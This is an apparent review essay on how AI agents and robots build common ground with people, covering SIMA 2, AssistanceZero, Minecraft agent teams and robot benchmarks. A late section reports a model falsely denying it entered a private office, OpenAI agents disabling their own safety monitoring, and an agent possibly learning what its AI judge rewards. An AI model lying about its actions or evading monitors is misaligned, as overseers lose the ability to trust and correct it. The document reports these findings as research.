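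People usually need fewer words to understand each other as they build common ground. Someone who first asks for "the tall blue cup with the broken handle" may soon need only "the broken one". *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether this also happens with an AI, in a task where a helper guides a worker towards a target arrangement. When the helper and worker could see the same view, human helpers wrote less as the trials went on, while AI helpers kept writing about as much.

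Asking a model to write less solves only part of this problem. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a game in which partners identify things from each other's descriptions. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. Pairs with this version wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and were more accurate than pairs with the ordinary GPT-5. People still rated human partners higher on every question in the final survey. Short messages save effort only if both partners know what the missing words were, and a model can learn to be brief without keeping track of whether its partner knows them.

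### The case for coordinating without words

If messages take time and attention, a partner who doesn't need them has an advantage. A cook who carries an onion towards the pot shows their partner what they are doing without stopping to explain it. On this view, researchers should teach agents to read and adapt to behaviour, and many teams can do without language.

Hu and Sadigh describe three lines of research on coordinating with people. The first designs learning algorithms inspired by human cognition. The second uses human data, as Carroll and colleagues did in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), where they modelled how people behave so that an agent could learn to work with them. The third trains a varied collection of artificial partners and then an agent that can work well with all of them, as Strouse and colleagues did in *Collaborating with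 Humans without Human Data* (2021). An agent trained with many conventions should depend less on any one of them, so this approach addresses the problem of private codes without using language.

Researchers have continued to develop this approach and test it with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with a variety of imperfect partners played *Overcooked* with 40 people. Their teams scored higher and had fewer collisions per delivery than teams with the comparison agents. *NestRL* (2026) describes an agent that learns to adapt while its partner is also adapting. In a study with 25 people, its teams improved from one game to the next, while teams with an earlier adaptive agent stayed about the same. People also reported less effort and frustration with the new agent. These gains are the opposite of the drawbacks that Zhang and colleagues found,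 since people got a more helpful partner and had nothing extra to read.

Much of this evidence comes from *Overcooked*, which may be too easy a test. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fail with unfamiliar partners in the standard game mainly because they reach situations they never met in training. Broader training can fix that without teaching an agent anything about conventions. The paper therefore introduced a new version with challenges that require partners to work out a shared signalling system during play, and exposure to every situation was no longer enough. So success in the older game shows that an agent can cope with varied behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can work out what a partner means.

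### Building a house with a silent assistant

The best case for silent coordination is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in *Minecraft*. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, and the assistant has no language input, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas CLIPS had to consider only four gems.

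The task is an *assistance game*, in which both partners earn the same reward but only the person knows the goal. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1, and each mistake loses 1. Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that the plan has a stone block in a certain place. Adding that block would earn 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 on average. If the probability were 0.4, adding the block would lose 0.2 on average, so the assistant would do better to wait until the person had revealed more of the plan.

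PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned little from this reward. Most of the blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to place almost none. Even after the researchers adjusted the reward and added an extra objective for placing correct blocks, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero trains one network to make several predictions, including which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions to estimate the rewards. With the same simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house. Hermann and colleagues' language learner likewise made little progress on task reward until it also learned to predict.

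The simulated person also had to be realistic. The researchers recorded five people building houses, sometimes alone and sometimes with a human helper, and trained a model to imitate them. They combined the model with planning so that it worked at about a human pace. In simulation, assistants trained with this partner were generally more helpful than those trained with a partner that built as efficiently as it could.

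Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

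The participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had made the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Breaking that one block served as a correction, like saying "no, the other one", and the person would have had to do it anyway. The language-conditioned follower in CerealBar, by contrast, needed a complete new instruction after a mistake.

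The study shows that an agent can be a useful partner without understanding any language, which is consistent with the arguments for grounding. But house-building suits this approach unusually well. Every block the person places stays in view as evidence of the plan, and the assistant can easily undo a mistake. Houses also resemble each other, so the assistant can infer much of the rest from a few blocks of one wall. The researchers note that some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require specific information. A person could give that information in a sentence before starting to build.

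Actions are also poor evidence about things the assistant can't see and jobs that nobody has started. A robot couldn't learn from a person's movements in the kitchen that they had already put the bowls away in another room, or would like the tea hotter tomorrow. Where researchers have compared using actions alone with using both actions and words, adding words has helped a lot. CLIPS, for example, was far better at identifying a person's goal from both than from actions alone, although the person was simulated. The *Minecraft* study didn't test how much words would have added. To measure this, experimenters could give half of the participants an assistant that also accepted spoken descriptions and corrections, and count the time people spent talking as part of the work.

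## Evidence from large systems and deployed products

Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant had no language at all. By contrast, companies build many of the newest agents on language models that could hold a conversation before anyone taught them to act. Fluency alone is of little use to these agents. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested two of Google DeepMind's Gemini models in ten virtual worlds without training them to play. Both models could probably have explained how to chop down a tree, but they could not reliably do it with a keyboard and mouse. Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, completed 3.2 per cent of its tasks, and the more capable Pro completed 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts.

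### Training SIMA 2

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a Flash-Lite model trained further to play 3D games. It receives the same screen image a player would see and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It was trained in seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research environments, one of which was the Playhouse.

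Most of the training data are recordings of people playing. Some people played alone and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other controlling the character. The paired recordings are better for teaching an agent how words relate to actions, because the instructions influenced what the player did, while descriptions written afterwards did not.

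These recordings don't show how an assistant should reason or reply to a user, so the team had Gemini Pro write suitable reasoning and dialogue for a fairly small number of them. SIMA 2 therefore learned to talk during tasks mainly from Gemini Pro's examples, rather than from people's reactions to its own remarks.

The last stage of SIMA 2's training was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. People had suggested many of these tasks after exploring a game. SIMA 2 earned reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about what it saw. This stage came after training on a vast amount of text and many recordings of people, so SIMA 2's success isn't evidence that reward alone can teach language.

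Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities, although the team had mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the recordings to limit this. Its final scores were 8.4 per cent below the original model's on a coding test, 15.4 per cent below on mathematics and 19.5 per cent below on science. The team call these losses modest, but a drop of nearly a fifth in science seems large when general knowledge is the main reason for starting from a language model.

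### Familiar and unfamiliar games

In the ten worlds where it had trained, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent that had learned its language from scratch. Programs scored some tasks, and five people watched a video of each attempt at the others. In some tests, the agent also had to stop once it had finished, so it couldn't pass by reaching the goal by chance and carrying on.

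SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced players who had the same time limits. But some of those limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2's weakest areas included combat and gathering resources.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never played, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks of 26 kinds out of 50, compared with two for SIMA 1. To gauge how hard the tasks were, the team recruited people who played video games but were new to these two. On their first attempts, these players completed about 19 per cent of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from *ASKA*.

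The researchers warn against reading too much into this comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to explore badly. The comparison also leaves out people's main advantage, which is that they learn quickly. The researchers counted only first attempts because a person could learn a game's controls and layout within two or three tasks. Later attempts would matter more to someone choosing a partner for a whole evening.

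### Practice that Gemini sets and scores

SIMA 2 can keep learning without new recordings of people. One Gemini model suggests tasks that look achievable, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

The team first tried this with a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than people who had played the game for hours.

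Those scores came from the same kind of judge that guided the training, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. This is a milder version of the problem that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. The team adjusted the judge's scoring rubric to match people's preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. A second experiment, in which the researchers told SIMA 2 step by step how to advance through the game, is more convincing. After practising on tasks that Gemini generated, SIMA 2 got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

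Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' figures implied hundreds of hours of human demonstrations for one simple BabyAI level, so practice of this kind could save people a great deal of teaching. But it can teach an agent only what Gemini can judge from a video. For example, Gemini can detect that the campfire is out, but not that the person playing wanted to keep it burning until the others came back.

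### Conversation with a player

SIMA 2 can talk as well as act. In *No Man's Sky*, a user asked it to look at some egg-shaped objects and find out what they were made of. It confirmed the request, walked over, read the label on the screen and replied that the objects seemed to be plants containing carbon. When a user told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house. The team also report that it can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous.

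They present these abilities as examples. They measured whether the agent carried out instructions, but not how often it asked a useful question or how much a player achieved with its help. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the public announcement, calls the agent an "interactive gaming companion" and describes working with it as "less like giving it commands and more like collaborating". This is the testers' impression, and no measurement supports it. People in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen also felt that one agent understood them better, but their scores with it were no higher. The older Playhouse study gave better evidence on this point, because the people who judged the agent had just spent five minutes giving it instructions.

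SIMA 2 also has a short memory, which the team accepted so that the agent could react quickly. On its own, it mostly follows the latest instruction. To use earlier ones, it needed Gemini Pro, which periodically reviewed the recent video, kept a written summary and sent SIMA 2 new instructions. The combined agent could remember a request to do the opposite of whatever the user said next. It could also play a guessing game in which it explored, asked questions and used the answers to identify an object the user had in mind.

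Liu and Yu's *Overcooked* agent similarly used a slow model for conversation and a fast one for cooking. In both designs, the slow part holds most of the agent's information about the conversation. If a player says "no, the other one" while the character is reaching for something, the fast part may have to respond before the slow part has determined what "other" refers to.

### Four agents and a dragon

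In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) found that language can also coordinate agents over a much longer task. They put four agents, each running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in a new *Minecraft* world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents decided for themselves how to share the work. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters and died 605 times.

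They sent 229 chat messages, or about one every seven minutes, and kept shared notes. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Another, auratian, answered within a minute with a different plan, and the team soon settled into roles. Much later, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the way to the dragon. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so auratian and janesick both told a third agent, bulicame, exactly where the items were and when they would disappear. Bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

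The agents also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with valuable powder, and the fourth agent pointed out the contradiction. Clark and Brennan would call this repair. Teammates need it because they can't rely on what has been said unless someone corrects the errors.

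The chat probably helped, but one run with no comparison team without chat can't show how much. Faldor and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a single agent, running Claude Opus 5, killed the dragon at a higher difficulty setting, although it had 37 ready-made *Minecraft* tools and the team of four had none. Tessera and colleagues provide better evidence that messages help such teams, because they removed the messages from their survival game and measured the drop in performance.

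The run is also a weak test of grounding because the agents received no visual input. A software library gave them the name and position of every nearby block, including blocks hidden behind rock, so they could match "iron ore" in a message to "iron ore" in the data. Text versions of BabyAI have the same weakness.

The team included no people. People wrote one paragraph about the objective and some general instructions on working carefully, then watched. The agents shared a model, a set of tools and a way of writing notes, while a human teammate would have shared only the chat and would have had to keep up with three partners who were writing a new program every few minutes.

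### Robots at work

The latest robots can do useful physical work, but the main reports of this work describe little conversation. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, a humanoid robot running the company's models sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. One model tracked the whole job, and the new vision-language-action model moved the robot's arms and hands. Google DeepMind reports a 96 per cent success rate but hasn't disclosed the number of trials or how long the work took.

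The production line set the order of the brackets and the robot worked autonomously, so workers' instructions had little effect on the result. The result is good evidence that the robot handled the brackets reliably, but it gives almost no evidence about whether someone on the line could have changed the robot's plan by talking to it.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, such as playing a given melody on a toy piano or carrying a box to a shelf. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, including every episode of the piano and abacus tasks and of fitting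 a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

These models had to use more of their instructions than the factory robot did, because the melody or the sum changed from scene to scene. The instruction still came from the benchmark, once, at the beginning, and no one changed it partway through or said they had already loaded the plates.

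General-purpose models seem to follow instructions better than specialised robot policies. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports results from RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. Four leading general models beat the specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one of those policies at handling objects. This fits the earlier finding that vision-language-action models often move smoothly towards the wrong thing.

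In one RoboColiseum example, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After receiving a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. This is a single case, but it shows how a person could help a robot that has connected the word "pot" to the right object but doesn't know how to hold it. A record of its earlier actions also helped GPT-6 Astra, which put blocks into a box in all four test layouts with the record but in only two without it, when it kept repeating the same failed movement.

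### Knowing the words and knowing the limits

A model that handles a situation well in text may still handle it badly when controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models almost always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures aren't estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home.

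They also found that another model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. People can build common ground with a robot only if its reports are true. Better perception would not fix these false reports, because the model already had the relevant information.

An agent can also understand an instruction and take it too far. This may have happened at OpenAI, where agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

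Suppose a parent tells a robot, "Don't let anything make a noise while the baby's asleep", and the robot switches off the smoke alarm. It has understood "anything", "noise" and "asleep", and recognized that the alarm makes noise. But it has missed that the alarm should stay on, a limit the parent didn't think to mention because any adult would have assumed it. In the terms used for conversation, this limit was missing from the common ground, even though the robot had grounded the words.

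Most of the tests described so far would not detect this failure, because the room was quiet, as the parent had asked. To detect it, experimenters would have to include things the robot could interfere with but the person would want left alone, then check them afterwards.

Google DeepMind released a new test of a related problem, a set of several hundred harmful prompts disguised as ordinary requests to a robot. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. The test measures whether a model refuses requests it should not carry out at all, whereas the parent's request was reasonable and the robot should have followed it up to a point.

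### Counting the person's time

A success rate doesn't show whether the people around an agent are better off. Suppose a factory worker takes 10 seconds to pick out a bracket, and a robot does the job correctly 96 per cent of the time. If the worker needs three minutes to find and fix each mistake, that averages 0.04 × 180 = 7.2 seconds per bracket, so the robot saves 2.8 seconds of the worker's time. If each mistake takes five minutes, the average rises to 12 seconds, and the worker would have been quicker without the robot. Time spent watching the robot or explaining the job to it would add to these averages.

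The comparison also has to isolate the effect of language. SIMA 2 did better than SIMA 1, but besides the ability to converse, it had a stronger underlying model, new kinds of training data and reinforcement learning. To measure what conversation adds, researchers could give some players SIMA 2 as it is and others a version that obeys instructions but can't reply or ask questions. They would compare how far the players got and how long they spent typing.

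Companies that already have many users are well placed to do this. KRAFTON and Ubisoft have worked on game companions that take spoken commands. A studio could randomly assign players to a companion that takes spoken commands, the same companion with a menu of commands, or one that plays alongside them without taking commands. It could then record how many matches they won, how often they had to repeat themselves, and whether they kept the companion switched on when they had a choice. This would be stronger evidence than the preferences *F.A.C.U.L* collected. Including the companion that takes no commands would be important because the silent teams scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen experiment.
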